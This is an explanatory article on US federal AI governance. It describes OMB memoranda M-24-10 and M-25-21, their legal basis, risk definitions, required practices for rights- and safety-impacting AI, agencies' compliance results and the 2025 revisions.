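# Minimum Risk Management Practices for AI in US Federal Agencies: OMB Memoranda M-24-10 and M-25-21

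## Where the practices came from: statutes, executive orders and the 2023 draft

Minimum risk management practices are precautions that US federal agencies must take before and while they use artificial intelligence that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. For example, an agency has to test the system under realistic conditions and record its expected benefits and possible harms. The practices apply to nearly every agency in the executive branch. If an agency cannot carry them out for a particular use of AI, it has to stop that use until it can, unless it obtains a written exception.

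President Biden's director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), Young (2024), first imposed the practices on 28 March 2024 in a memorandum titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually known by its number, M-24-10. A year later President Trump's director, Vought (2025), replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which keeps a shorter version of the practices.

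### What force an OMB memorandum has

OMB, part of the Executive Office of the President, prepares the president's budget and oversees agency management, including information technology. It issues many of its instructions as numbered memoranda to agency heads, and M-24-10 was the tenth of fiscal year 2024.

Such a memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it affects companies that sell AI only through their agency customers. For systems already in use, Young suggested that agencies ask vendors to voluntarily supply documentation or run tests. The practices also do not bind state governments that spend federal grants, although agencies may consider the practices when setting grant criteria.

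The public also cannot enforce the memorandum. Young wrote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and M-25-21 repeats the wording. If an agency cuts off someone's benefits based on the output of a system it never tested, that person cannot sue under M-24-10. They can still rely on the constitutional right to due process or on the statutes that govern agency decisions, because the practices add to existing law without replacing it.

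### Two statutes and two executive orders

M-24-10 is based on two acts of Congress, which only Congress can repeal, and two executive orders, which a president can revoke at any time.

The earliest of the four is Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The order (Federal Register, 2020) sets nine principles for AI in civilian agencies, including that it be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. It also required agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Within 120 days of finishing its first list, each agency had to plan how to fix or retire any AI that fell short of the principles. This was an early but much weaker form of the later rule that agencies must switch off AI that does not comply, because agencies had only to "strive" to carry out their plans, "subject to existing resource levels".

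Congress passed the AI in Government Act later the same month. Its text is now in the notes to *Responsibility of Director*, a section of the U.S. Code on OMB's duties. The act gave OMB 180 days to publish a draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI and 270 days to issue the final one. The memorandum had to recommend ways of removing barriers to AI while protecting civil rights, and identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. Each agency then had to publish a plan for complying with it. OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

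By that timetable the draft was due in June 2021 and the final text in September 2021. OMB missed both dates by more than two years. The delay was part of a wider pattern described in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025). Under a 2019 order, only 5 of 40 agencies published the required AI plans.

In December 2022 Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act made the yearly list of AI uses a statutory duty for five years, so the duty lapses by early 2028 unless Congress renews it. It also required OMB to consider the nine principles of Executive Order 13960 when writing the overdue memorandum.

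The last piece was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. It directed OMB to set "required minimum risk-management practices" for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, as quoted by the Center for American Progress (2024), a think tank. That phrase gave the practices their name. The order also created the post of Chief AI Officer.

These documents gave OMB its authority, but many of the ideas behind the practices were older. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both memoranda to a decade of advocacy by civil society groups, companies and academics. That work led to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the White House science office published in 2022. The Blueprint was then a direct source for M-24-10.

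President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. His own 2020 order and both statutes remained in force. In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), the civil liberties organization, urged the administration to preserve M-24-10's safeguards, arguing that federal law mandates them. Federal law plainly mandates the list of AI uses, but it mandates the practices only in part. Congress required OMB to issue a memorandum and to identify best practices against discrimination, but neither act lists the individual practices or requires an agency to switch off an AI system. A later OMB must therefore keep some memorandum in force, though it has wide freedom over the contents.

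### The inventory and the Chief AI Officer

The yearly list is called the AI use case inventory. A use case is one application of AI for one purpose, and the practices apply to the use case rather than the software product. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its published reply to comments on the draft of M-24-10, illustrates why with a program that summarizes text. Testing it for use on news articles is very different from testing it for use on veterans' benefits applications.

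Each agency has to update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. From 2024, agencies also had to mark which use cases affect rights or safety and report how they were managing the risks. The inventory is the main way for outsiders to learn that a system exists.

Each agency's Chief AI Officer (CAIO) is responsible for all this. Young gave agencies 60 days to name one. The CAIO advises the head of the agency on AI, keeps the inventory, promotes the use of AI and oversees compliance with the practices. Only the CAIO may excuse a use case from a practice, and the CAIO cannot delegate that decision. At the 24 large agencies that the Chief Financial Officers Act covers, the CAIO must be a senior executive.

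Wang and colleagues found that 80 of 266 agencies had publicly named a CAIO by 20 October 2024, including all 24 large agencies. The overall share looks low partly because the count includes bureaus inside larger departments. Of the 80 CAIOs, 71 also held another post, often chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science. In interviews with the researchers, some CAIOs said that holding two posts made sense given tight deadlines and little money, while others at larger agencies saw the case for a full-time post. The arrangement could also create a conflict of interest, because an official who runs an agency's technology may rule on exceptions for systems that their own office wants to deploy.

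### What falls outside the rules

Neither memorandum applies to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that broadly covers systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices for any of their AI, although OMB encourages them to. The Department of Defense must follow the practices for AI outside national security systems, but it does not have to list its use cases individually and reports only totals.

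Some activities are out of scope at every agency, mainly basic research and writing rules for other people's AI. An agency is also exempt when it examines a company's AI product because it suspects the company of breaking the law, but not when it uses the same product to investigate somebody else.

Both executive orders excluded independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, from their definition of "agency". OMB included them by adopting the broader definition in the two statutes.

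### The 2023 draft and the public comments

Young released a draft of the memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, for comment on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed his order. The draft already contained most of the final structure, including the CAIOs, the expanded inventory, the lists of purposes that OMB presumed to be risky, and the practices. Under the draft, agencies had to comply by 1 August 2024 "or else stop using" the AI in question.

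The draft covered more uses of AI than the final text. It treated AI as rights-impacting if its output served as "a basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone. Some commenters objected that the definitions would cover harmless uses. M-24-10 requires the output to be "a principal basis" for the decision, a stricter test that leaves agencies more room to conclude that a system merely assists.

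OMB received 208 submissions by the close of the comment period on 5 December 2023, and published its replies together with the final memorandum.

One commenter doubted that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had any legal power to make agencies stop using AI. OMB cited the two statutes and its long-standing authority to set binding policy on how agencies manage information. That answer is defensible, but the text of the statutes gives it weak support. The 2020 act refers to recommending approaches and identifying best practices. The strongest phrase OMB could quote from the 2022 act is a catch-all that lets the director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to the appropriate use of information. The question of legal power may hardly matter for most agencies, since they answer to the president anyway. It matters more for the independent regulators, which OMB covered by using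 the statutes' definition of an agency.

Other commenters thought the rule too weak and wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to that one in advance. M-24-10 therefore attaches no fixed penalty to a missed deadline. Whether an agency stops using a noncompliant system depends on the agency itself and on how closely OMB oversees it.

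Commenters also objected to the exclusion of national security systems. They feared that an agency could shield a policing or immigration tool by citing a trivial security function, and they asked what would happen to systems that serve both civilian and intelligence agencies. OMB made no changes, answering that Executive Order 14110 had reserved national security systems for a separate presidential memorandum and that federal law limits which systems qualify. This answer explains why OMB could not include these systems, but it does not resolve the question about shared systems.

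Some submissions asked for outright bans on uses such as predictive policing, emotion recognition, and software that sorts people into categories by their physical features. OMB refused, reasoning that agencies must in any case give up AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks. However, the agency that wants the system also judges whether its benefits outweigh its risks. OMB made some concessions on facial recognition. It added advice on buying such systems and expanded the list of presumed rights-impacting uses to cover identifying suspects, missing persons and victims, and scanning crowds in public places.

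OMB also rejected risk tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into levels with different obligations. Some commenters had proposed a closed list of covered uses instead, but OMB thought that risk depends heavily on context and that no list could capture everything the federal government does. It kept a general definition, backed by a list of presumed uses, and called this "more streamlined" than tiers. The drawback is that a borderline use case carries either all of the duties or none, depending on how the agency reads the definition.

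The draft also required agencies to let people opt out of AI and deal with a human where practicable. Taken literally, that might have let the target of a fraud inquiry refuse to have software examine their claims. After comments on this and other practices, OMB kept the opt-out but named cases where it may not be appropriate, such as fraud detection, cybersecurity incidents and criminal investigations.

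Commenters also worried that CAIOs could grant exceptions too freely. The draft had asked them only to report exceptions to OMB, and an exception lasted as long as the AI remained in use. The final version requires CAIOs to confirm each year that every exception is still justified, and agencies must publish a summary with the reasons. OMB was less receptive to a request that CAIOs give up their other jobs once agencies had set up dedicated AI offices. The draft had required managing AI to be "the CAIO's primary role" at a large agency, and M-24-10 changed this to "a primary role".

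Many commenters called the August deadline unrealistic, partly because OMB still had to issue separate rules on buying AI. OMB moved the date to 1 December 2024, which gave agencies eight months from the final memorandum instead of four.

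## What M-24-10 required of agencies from March 2024

M-24-10 required every agency to review its current and planned uses of AI and determine which ones the practices covered. Suppose, for example, that an agency pays disability benefits and wants a tool that reads each claim file and recommends whether to approve the claim. A human examiner sees the recommendation before deciding.

The example is hypothetical, but agencies already use related software. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) processes some claims with a machine-learning tool called Automated Decision Support and plans to extend it to more types of claim, according to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). The Social Security Administration has IMAGEN, a program that picks out key evidence in applicants' medical records. *Phase One Report* (2025), by the independent Task Force on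 Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits, describes IMAGEN and the risks of such tools.

### Definitions and the "principal basis" test

An agency first had to determine whether its tool counted as AI. M-24-10 used the definition in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019, which covers machine learning, however simple the model, but not software that only follows rules written by people. The minimum practices therefore did not apply to a tool that checked each claim against a fixed list of criteria, however many people it turned down, but they could apply to a model with a handful of variables if it had learned from past claims.

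The agency then had to decide whether the use was rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. AI is rights-impacting if its output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific person or entity. The decision must also have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit or employment
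- access to critical government resources or services, or the ability to apply for them.

AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. The definition does not require an effect on any identifiable person, so software that controls a water treatment plant can meet it.

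The claims tool clearly concerns access to government services. It is harder to say whether its recommendation is "a principal basis" for the decision, because M-24-10 does not define the phrase. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, so the tool could qualify even if the examiner also reads the medical evidence. The examiner's signature does not rule this out, since the definition of AI includes systems that work under human oversight. An agency could still argue that the recommendation was a minor factor, and M-24-10 gives no threshold for judging that argument.

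Insight, another Social Security program, is hard to classify. It checks the text of disability decisions for possible problems, and analysts use its alerts when they recommend upholding or reversing a decision. Writing for the privacy group EPIC, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) argued in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* that Insight is rights-impacting because it affects access to benefits. She also noted that 20% of surveyed staff who used Insight had reported problems with the accuracy of its alerts. However, the definition also requires the alert to be a principal basis for the decision, and an analyst who checks an alert against the file and rejects it has hardly relied on it.

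### Presumed categories and determinations

To reduce this uncertainty, Young listed 14 purposes that agencies had to presume safety-impacting and 14 they had to presume rights-impacting. The safety list includes controlling dams and power grids, driving vehicles, detecting weapons and deciding whether to summon first responders. The rights list includes facial recognition and license plate readers in law enforcement, risk assessments in asylum cases, detecting emotions or deception, screening job applicants and tenants, and detecting student cheating. Medical diagnosis is on both lists. A use on neither list could still meet one of the definitions.

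The presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. AI can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it, so the presumption covered more AI than the definitions did. The claims tool falls under the entry for decisions about eligibility for critical government services.

An agency's CAIO could rebut the presumption with a determination, a formal finding that the use did not meet either definition and so escaped the practices. The CAIO had to:

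- consult other relevant officials and document a risk assessment of that particular system in its particular context
- make the decision personally, without delegating it
- report the determination to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence
- track all determinations centrally and reassess them if the conditions of use changed significantly
- certify every year that each determination was still valid, and publish a summary with the reasons.

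One determination could cover several closely related tools if their risks were substantially identical.

For the claims tool, the CAIO would have to show that examiners decide mainly on grounds other than its recommendation. Records of how often they disagree with it would help, although frequent agreement could mean either that they defer to the tool or that the tool is usually right. The case for not applying the practices is stronger for a program like IMAGEN, which highlights evidence without recommending an outcome. But the Task Force warns that if a tool highlights only evidence in favor of a claim, an examiner who sees nothing highlighted may infer that the claim should fail.

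The determination procedure covered only the listed purposes. If an agency concluded that an unlisted use met neither definition, it did not have to send OMB a determination and instead chose "neither" on the inventory form described in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024). VA tried to make such judgments more consistent. In *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, its CAIO, Worthington (2024), described an internal document that classifies a representative set of possible uses and gives a written reason for each.

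### The fifteen practices

Nine practices applied to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. The agency with the claims tool would have to follow all fifteen.

| Practice | Applied to | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI impact assessment | Both kinds | Before use |
| Real-world testing | Both kinds | Before use |
| Independent evaluation | Both kinds | Before use |
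| Ongoing monitoring | Both kinds | During use |
| Human review of risks, at least yearly | Both kinds | During use |
| Mitigation of new risks | Both kinds | During use |
| Operator training | Both kinds | During use |
| Human oversight of significant decisions | Both kinds | During use |
| Public notice in plain language | Both kinds | During use |
| Assessing and mitigating discrimination | Rights-impacting | Before use |
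| Consulting affected communities | Rights-impacting | Before and during use |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights-impacting | During use |
| Notifying people of adverse decisions | Rights-impacting | During use |
| Human review and remedy | Rights-impacting | During use |
| Opt-out | Rights-impacting | During use |

### Assessment, testing and evaluation before use

The AI impact assessment has three parts. In the first, the agency states the AI's purpose and expected benefit. Young wanted benefits that an agency could measure after launch, such as lower costs or shorter waits. If measurement was not feasible, the agency should explain why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. For disability claims, an obvious alternative is to hire more examiners. The Task Force attributes Social Security's backlog to understaffing and reports that the wait for an initial decision grew from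 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024.

In the second part, on risks, the agency identifies the people the AI will affect most and the ways the system could fail, including failures that arise when people use it. For example, the claims tool might misread a scanned record, or a hurried examiner might accept a mistaken denial. The agency then weighs the benefits against the risks, and it "should not use the AI" if the benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". Young wrote "should" here but "must" in most of the practices, which leaves some doubt about how binding the rule was. In its reply to public comments, OMB treated the rule as a direction to agencies.

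In the third part, the agency documents where the data came from, how good and representative it is, and whether it covers the range of cases the AI will be used on. According to a footnote, the outcome a model is trained to predict should adequately represent the real-world outcome the agency wants. This is a serious problem for the claims tool if it is trained on examiners' past decisions, because it would then predict what examiners decided, which may differ from who was entitled to benefits. The Task Force estimates that 48% of initial disability denials that claimants appeal end in an award. A model trained on the initial decisions would treat those denials as correct.

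If an agency could not get a vendor's data after a reasonable effort, it had to obtain enough descriptive information from the vendor to complete the assessment. Some commenters had objected that documenting huge training datasets was infeasible and could expose trade secrets. OMB replied that its wording already allowed detailed summaries, and kept the requirement because flawed training data affects how a system performs later.

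Agencies also had to test the AI under conditions as close as possible to real use, taking into account feedback from the people who operate it and those it affects. For the claims tool, this means giving working examiners a realistic mix of files. Some disability files exceed 1,000 pages, while applicants without health insurance may bring very little medical evidence, so good results on well-documented claims would not be enough. If the tests did not show that the AI would achieve its expected benefits and that the agency had sufficiently reduced the risks, the agency should not use it.

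An agency without access to a vendor's code, model or data still had to test the product. Young suggested sending it queries and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. Querying the product is more reliable, because a vendor that runs the test itself may have trained the system on the same data, which Young advised agencies to guard against. If a vendor refuses even to describe its data, M-24-10 offers no other substitute, so the agency would need a waiver or a different product.

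Finally, the system needed an independent evaluation by someone who had not been directly involved in developing it. The CAIO, an AI oversight board or another office in the same agency with testing duties could do this. The evaluator had to read at least the impact assessment and the test results, but did not have to repeat the tests. Worthington expected VA's first year of reviews to consist mainly of reading the evidence and comparing each system with the non-AI alternative.

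### Monitoring and oversight during use

Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it for declining performance, changes in its effect on people, and attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. At least once a year, people also had to review whether the risks, the benefits and the agency's needs had changed, and repeat the real-world test. The review had to include an internal authority that had not helped to develop or operate the system. OMB separated monitoring from the review in the final text because monitoring mainly concerns technical performance, while the review is a broader assessment.

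A significant modification also triggered a review. M-24-10 counted changes to a system's context, scope or purpose, as well as to its software, as significant if they meaningfully altered its effect on rights or safety. If the agency extended the claims tool from back injuries to mental illness, it would probably have to test the tool again even if the code stayed the same.

When an agency found a new risk through monitoring or a review, it had to reduce that risk by changing the AI or the procedure around it. For instance, the agency could require a second examiner to check every denial. If the risk remained unacceptable, the agency had to stop using the AI as soon as practicable.

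Agencies had to train operators periodically on the specific product, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily and overlook evidence against it. The Task Force notes that this bias may not appear at launch, when staff are still testing the tool, and may grow as they get used to it. Heavy caseloads make the bias worse. Social Security, for example, had 1.2 million initial disability claims pending in July 2024, more than twice as many as in 2017.

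The agency also had to identify the decisions that the AI was not allowed to make without additional human oversight. It could let the tool approve straightforward claims and send every proposed denial to an examiner, because M-24-10 does not require a person to approve every decision. Where a person could not step in quickly enough, the AI needed a fail-safe to minimize the risk of significant harm.

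The last of the nine practices was public notice. Agencies had to explain the system in plain language in its inventory entry and give reasonable and timely notice to people who dealt with a service that relied on the AI. Wherever feasible, a claimant should hear about the tool before it affects their claim. Earlier inventories often fell short of this standard. Tobin-Miyaji cites a Treasury Department chatbot entry that describes how the language model works but does not identify the intended users.

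Agencies did not have to publish the impact assessment. On OMB's reporting form, they chose from set answers to show whether they had completed one and described the main risks in their own words. The public could therefore learn that an assessment existed but could not check its reasoning.

### Further practices for rights-impacting AI

Before using the claims tool, the agency had to record whether its data included protected characteristics such as race or age. It was also supposed to check whether the model could use other information as a proxy for them, such as postal code for race. It then had to test whether the tool performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. The agency had to mitigate any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful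 discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for its decisions.

These comparisons require demographic data that an agency may not have. Social Security has not collected data on race and ethnicity for decades, which the Task Force calls a serious obstacle. Some commenters on the draft wanted agencies to be able to link such data to people's records more easily, while others feared that agencies would misuse it. OMB settled on steps that agencies could take with data they could already readily access, so the practice is weakest where an agency has the least demographic data.

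Even with data, a disparity can be hard to interpret. The Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to select some disability claims for faster approval, and it hired the research firm Abt Associates to check the model for bias. Abt found that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among the selected claims. But most of those claims involved cancer, and the study did not establish whether the model was biased.

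The agency also had to consult affected communities, which here would include claimants, disability organizations and the examiners, and use their feedback in designing and running the tool. Young offered several methods, including public hearings, written comments and watching people use the system. The agency could still use the tool after negative feedback, but should not if it concluded from that feedback that the tool would do more harm than good. After launch, the agency had to keep monitoring for discrimination and safely discontinue the tool if it could not sufficiently mitigate the problem.

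If use of the tool led to a denial, the agency had to notify the claimant, give them a way to contact the agency and explain any right to appeal. M-24-10 did not create a new right to an explanation of the decision, but agencies still had to provide one where existing law required it. Agencies could delay notice in some cases, such as during an active criminal investigation.

Where practicable and lawful, a claimant who wanted to contest the result was entitled to timely consideration by a person and, if appropriate, a remedy. Agencies could use their existing appeals process, which avoids building a second system but makes the safeguard only as good as that process. The Task Force describes long waits for disability appeals and notes that not everyone manages to appeal. Where an appeal was impossible, the agency had to arrange another form of human oversight.

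People also had to have a convenient way to opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative. The exceptions were broad:

- The agency did not have to offer an opt-out where it was impracticable or inconsistent with law or government-wide guidance.
- No opt-out was necessary if the agency used the AI solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation.
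- The CAIO could waive the opt-out after demonstrating that the human alternative would be less fair, for example because it disadvantaged a protected group.
- The CAIO could also waive it if an opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency.

Because the fraud exception contains the word "solely," it would not apply to the claims tool if the tool both recommended decisions and flagged suspected fraud. A claimant would keep the right to have a person assess eligibility without the tool. The agency could still plead undue hardship, and might well succeed if it had a large backlog.

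### Exclusions, extensions and waivers

The practices did not apply when an agency was evaluating a product only to decide whether to buy it, or was using AI only to carry out the practices themselves, as in a controlled test. The agency could therefore run the claims tool on old files before completing the assessment. The exclusion did not cover letting the tool influence live claims, although Young encouraged pilots with strong safeguards as the final stage of testing.

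If an existing use could not feasibly comply by 1 December 2024, the agency could ask OMB for a non-renewable extension of up to one year. The agency had to apply by 15 October 2024, explain why it could not comply, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and give a plan for full compliance.

An agency's own CAIO could waive one or more practices for a single use case, with no fixed end date. The CAIO could do so if following the practice would increase risks to rights or safety overall, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, the CAIO might waive part of the discrimination test if collecting sensitive data from claimants would endanger their privacy more than the test would protect them. The second ground is open to wider interpretation, since an agency with a long queue of claims could describe many delays as unacceptable.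 The CAIO had to document, report and recertify a waiver in the same way as a determination.

VA had issued no waivers by September 2024. Worthington wrote that the department would first try to fix a noncompliant system. If that failed, it would weigh the benefits and risks of removing the system before deciding on an extension, a waiver or removal. VA could shut a system down by blocking its connection at the edge of the department's network or by denying its authority to operate, the official approval a federal IT system needs to run.

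## The first deadline and the April 2025 replacement

### The December 2024 results

OMB extended the 1 December 2024 deadline for about nine in ten of the AI uses that M-24-10 covered. By 17 December, 37 agencies had reported 1,757 uses of AI and classified 227 of them as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) attributes 145 of the 227 to VA. The federal CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) reports that OMB granted extensions of up to one year for 206 uses. If all 206 were among the 227, as the Council's page implies, at least 124 belonged to VA.

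Agencies most often asked for more time to carry out independent evaluations, mitigate new risks and complete impact assessments. For each request, OMB considered the agency's reasons, its plans for limiting the risks in the meantime, and whether a refusal might interrupt a critical government service. The last criterion weakened the threat behind the deadline, because the more an agency depended on a system, the stronger its case for running it without all the safeguards.

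In *AI in Action*, the federal chief information officer, Martorana (2025), gave a more favorable account. She wrote that by 16 December agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. She added that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", although 206 of the 227 uses had received one.

The percentages could still be correct. An agency needed an extension if it fell short on even one practice, so a use could have both a finished impact assessment and an extension, as at least 161 did on these figures. Assessments and evaluations were also among the practices that agencies cited most often in their requests, which is harder to explain because by mid-December at most 45 uses lacked an assessment and at most 68 lacked an evaluation. Agencies may have finished some of this work after the October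 cutoff for requests. They may also have cited so many practices that even the most common ones applied to a minority of uses. Neither Martorana nor the CIO Council gave a count for each practice.

A high completion rate for two practices does not mean that most uses complied with all of them. Martorana also reported that nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing the result or opting out of the AI. M-24-10's exceptions may have covered some of the others.

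The December totals left out the Justice Department, which submitted its inventory late. On 23 January 2025, OMB updated the totals to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, including 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses. Justice accounted for all 124 of the uses added to that category. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* lists 241 entries, up from 15 a year earlier and one more than OMB counted. The department wrote that it would provide more information later, including its strategies for mitigating risk. It had also not decided how to classify the AI in its electronic litigation tools, which it uses in rights-impacting settings but for varying purposes.

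The updated figures suggest that agencies interpreted the definitions differently. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most uses of any agency, 271, but classified only 4 as rights- or safety-impacting, compared with 145 of 229 at VA. Part of the gap reflects the agencies' different work, since VA runs hospitals while Health and Human Services mostly funds, regulates and studies health care, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

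### What the compliance plans revealed

The compliance plans that M-24-10 required by late September 2024 had already shown that agencies were unevenly prepared. Wang and colleagues found that by 20 October, 42 agencies had posted a plan and 13 more had stated that they did not intend to use covered AI. All 24 large agencies posted a plan, five of them late. These 24 and 11 other sizable independent agencies had a combined compliance rate of 86%, compared with 12% under the 2019 order.

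Tobin-Miyaji reported a lower figure, 31 plans from 50 agencies. She counted only plans that EPIC could readily find and used a different list of agencies, so the two rates are not comparable.

Both studies found that many plans lacked detail. Of the 42 plans that Wang and colleagues scored, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 14 explained how that body would achieve its aims. Twenty-five agencies reported writing guidance on generative AI, but only 9 explained how their safeguards would work. Tobin-Miyaji criticized agencies for mostly repeating M-24-10's requirements without relating them to real systems. The Department of Energy, for example, assigned the practices to a working group but did not describe its criteria or what would happen if a use of AI did not meet them.

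She also criticized VA's plan for omitting an app that tracks veterans' mental health by running in the background of their phones and recording which other apps they use and for how long. This criticism is partly misdirected, because the plans were meant to describe an agency's procedures and individual systems belonged in the inventory. However, the inventory entry did not explain that the app compares users with people who have known conditions such as depression, which Tobin-Miyaji had to find in an old VA news release.

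Lack of money may help explain the slow progress. The Department of Commerce called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement, and 65% of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budget documents. Excluding the Department of Defense, agencies that requested money for the CAIO's office asked for an average of $270,000.

### The change of administration

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later, as the Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports. The new order directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). On 3 April 2025, Vought issued M-25-21, which rescinded M-24-10 entirely.

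When M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, a one-year extension still had almost eight months to run. M-25-21 does not mention the extensions. It gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following a new set of practices, with no procedure for extending that date. For an AI use with a full one-year extension, M-24-10's requirement to comply or stop using the AI never took effect, and the new deadline fell four months after the extension would have ended.

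### The seven practices in M-25-21

M-25-21 replaced the two categories of AI with a single one, high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if an agency relies on the AI's output as a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on:

- a person's or entity's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
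- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information.

This is close to the combined scope of the old definitions, although the environment is no longer on the list. As before, a use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision. Agencies must follow seven practices for every high-impact use:

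1. Test the AI before deploying it and prepare plans for mitigating its risks.
2. Complete an AI impact assessment.
3. Monitor the AI for problems with performance or security and for possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
4. Train the people who operate it and assess their skills.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
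7. Let users and the public comment on the AI, where appropriate, and take their comments into account.

Under M-25-21, the impact assessment still covers the AI's purpose, expected benefits, data and possible harms. The agency must now also consider the effects of not using AI, summarize the direct costs and expected savings, and set a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system identifies gaps in the assessment, and an official then signs it to accept the risk.

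The signature is new, and it makes one identifiable person responsible for the decision. M-25-21 directs agencies to let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the program's results. For the disability claims tool, that could be the manager whose job is to reduce the backlog, who knows the program well but also has a strong reason to want the tool. Whoever signs must receive the independent reviewer's comments, but M-25-21 gives the reviewer no power to block the system.

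### How the requirements changed

| Requirement | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with cost analysis and signed risk acceptance |
| Benefits must outweigh risks | Agency should not use the AI otherwise | No such test |
| Independent evaluation | Separate practice | Part of the impact assessment |
| Human review of risks | At least yearly, with new tests | Periodic, where feasible |
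| Operator training | Required | Required |
| Human oversight | Required | Required |
| Public notice | Required | Dropped, apart from the inventory |
| Discrimination | Separate duties to test, mitigate and monitor | Addressed in the impact assessment and monitoring |
| Public feedback | Consultation with affected communities, for rights-impacting AI | Option to comment, for all high-impact AI |
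| Notice of adverse decisions | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI | For all high-impact AI |
| Opt-out | For rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Stopping noncompliant AI | Required | Required |

M-25-21 still makes agencies record a system's expected benefits and potential harms, but it no longer tells them to reject a system whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks. The closest substitute is an instruction to stop using high-impact AI when "proper risk mitigation is not possible". A tool that saves almost no time, and whose risks have been reduced to a moderate level, could therefore fail M-24-10's test but pass M-25-21's.

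The change in the discrimination practices has larger consequences. M-24-10 required agencies to compare performance across demographic groups, whereas M-25-21 requires a description of any information in the data about legally protected groups, along with planned measures against anticipated harms "such as unlawful discrimination". The agency with the claims tool could meet this requirement without comparing error rates across groups. Discrimination law still applies, and agencies must monitor for violations where feasible, but an agency that never makes the comparison may not discover a disparity until people complain.

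People affected by AI may also find it harder to know that they have something to complain about. M-25-21 preserves appeals but no longer requires agencies to tell people that a service uses AI, or to notify them when AI contributes to a decision against them. A rejected disability claimant would normally still receive a denial letter under other law, but if the letter does not mention the AI tool, the claimant may appeal on medical grounds without questioning the tool's recommendation.

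M-25-21 formally extends appeals to uses that affect only safety, though the expansion is probably small. Software that controls a dam rarely makes a decision about an identifiable person who could appeal it, and medical diagnosis, where appeals matter more, was already on M-24-10's list of rights-impacting uses.

M-25-21 replaces the yearly review and retest with a requirement that agencies plan for reassessment after significant modifications. It sets no minimum interval otherwise, so each agency largely decides how often to review. If the claims tool stays the same while the mix of applicants gradually changes, the agency could wait several years before a full review, as long as its monitoring reveals no problem.

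### A narrower presumption

M-25-21 also made it easier for agencies to conclude that the practices do not apply. M-24-10 presumed that AI was covered if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. M-25-21's list covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, the same threshold as the general definition.

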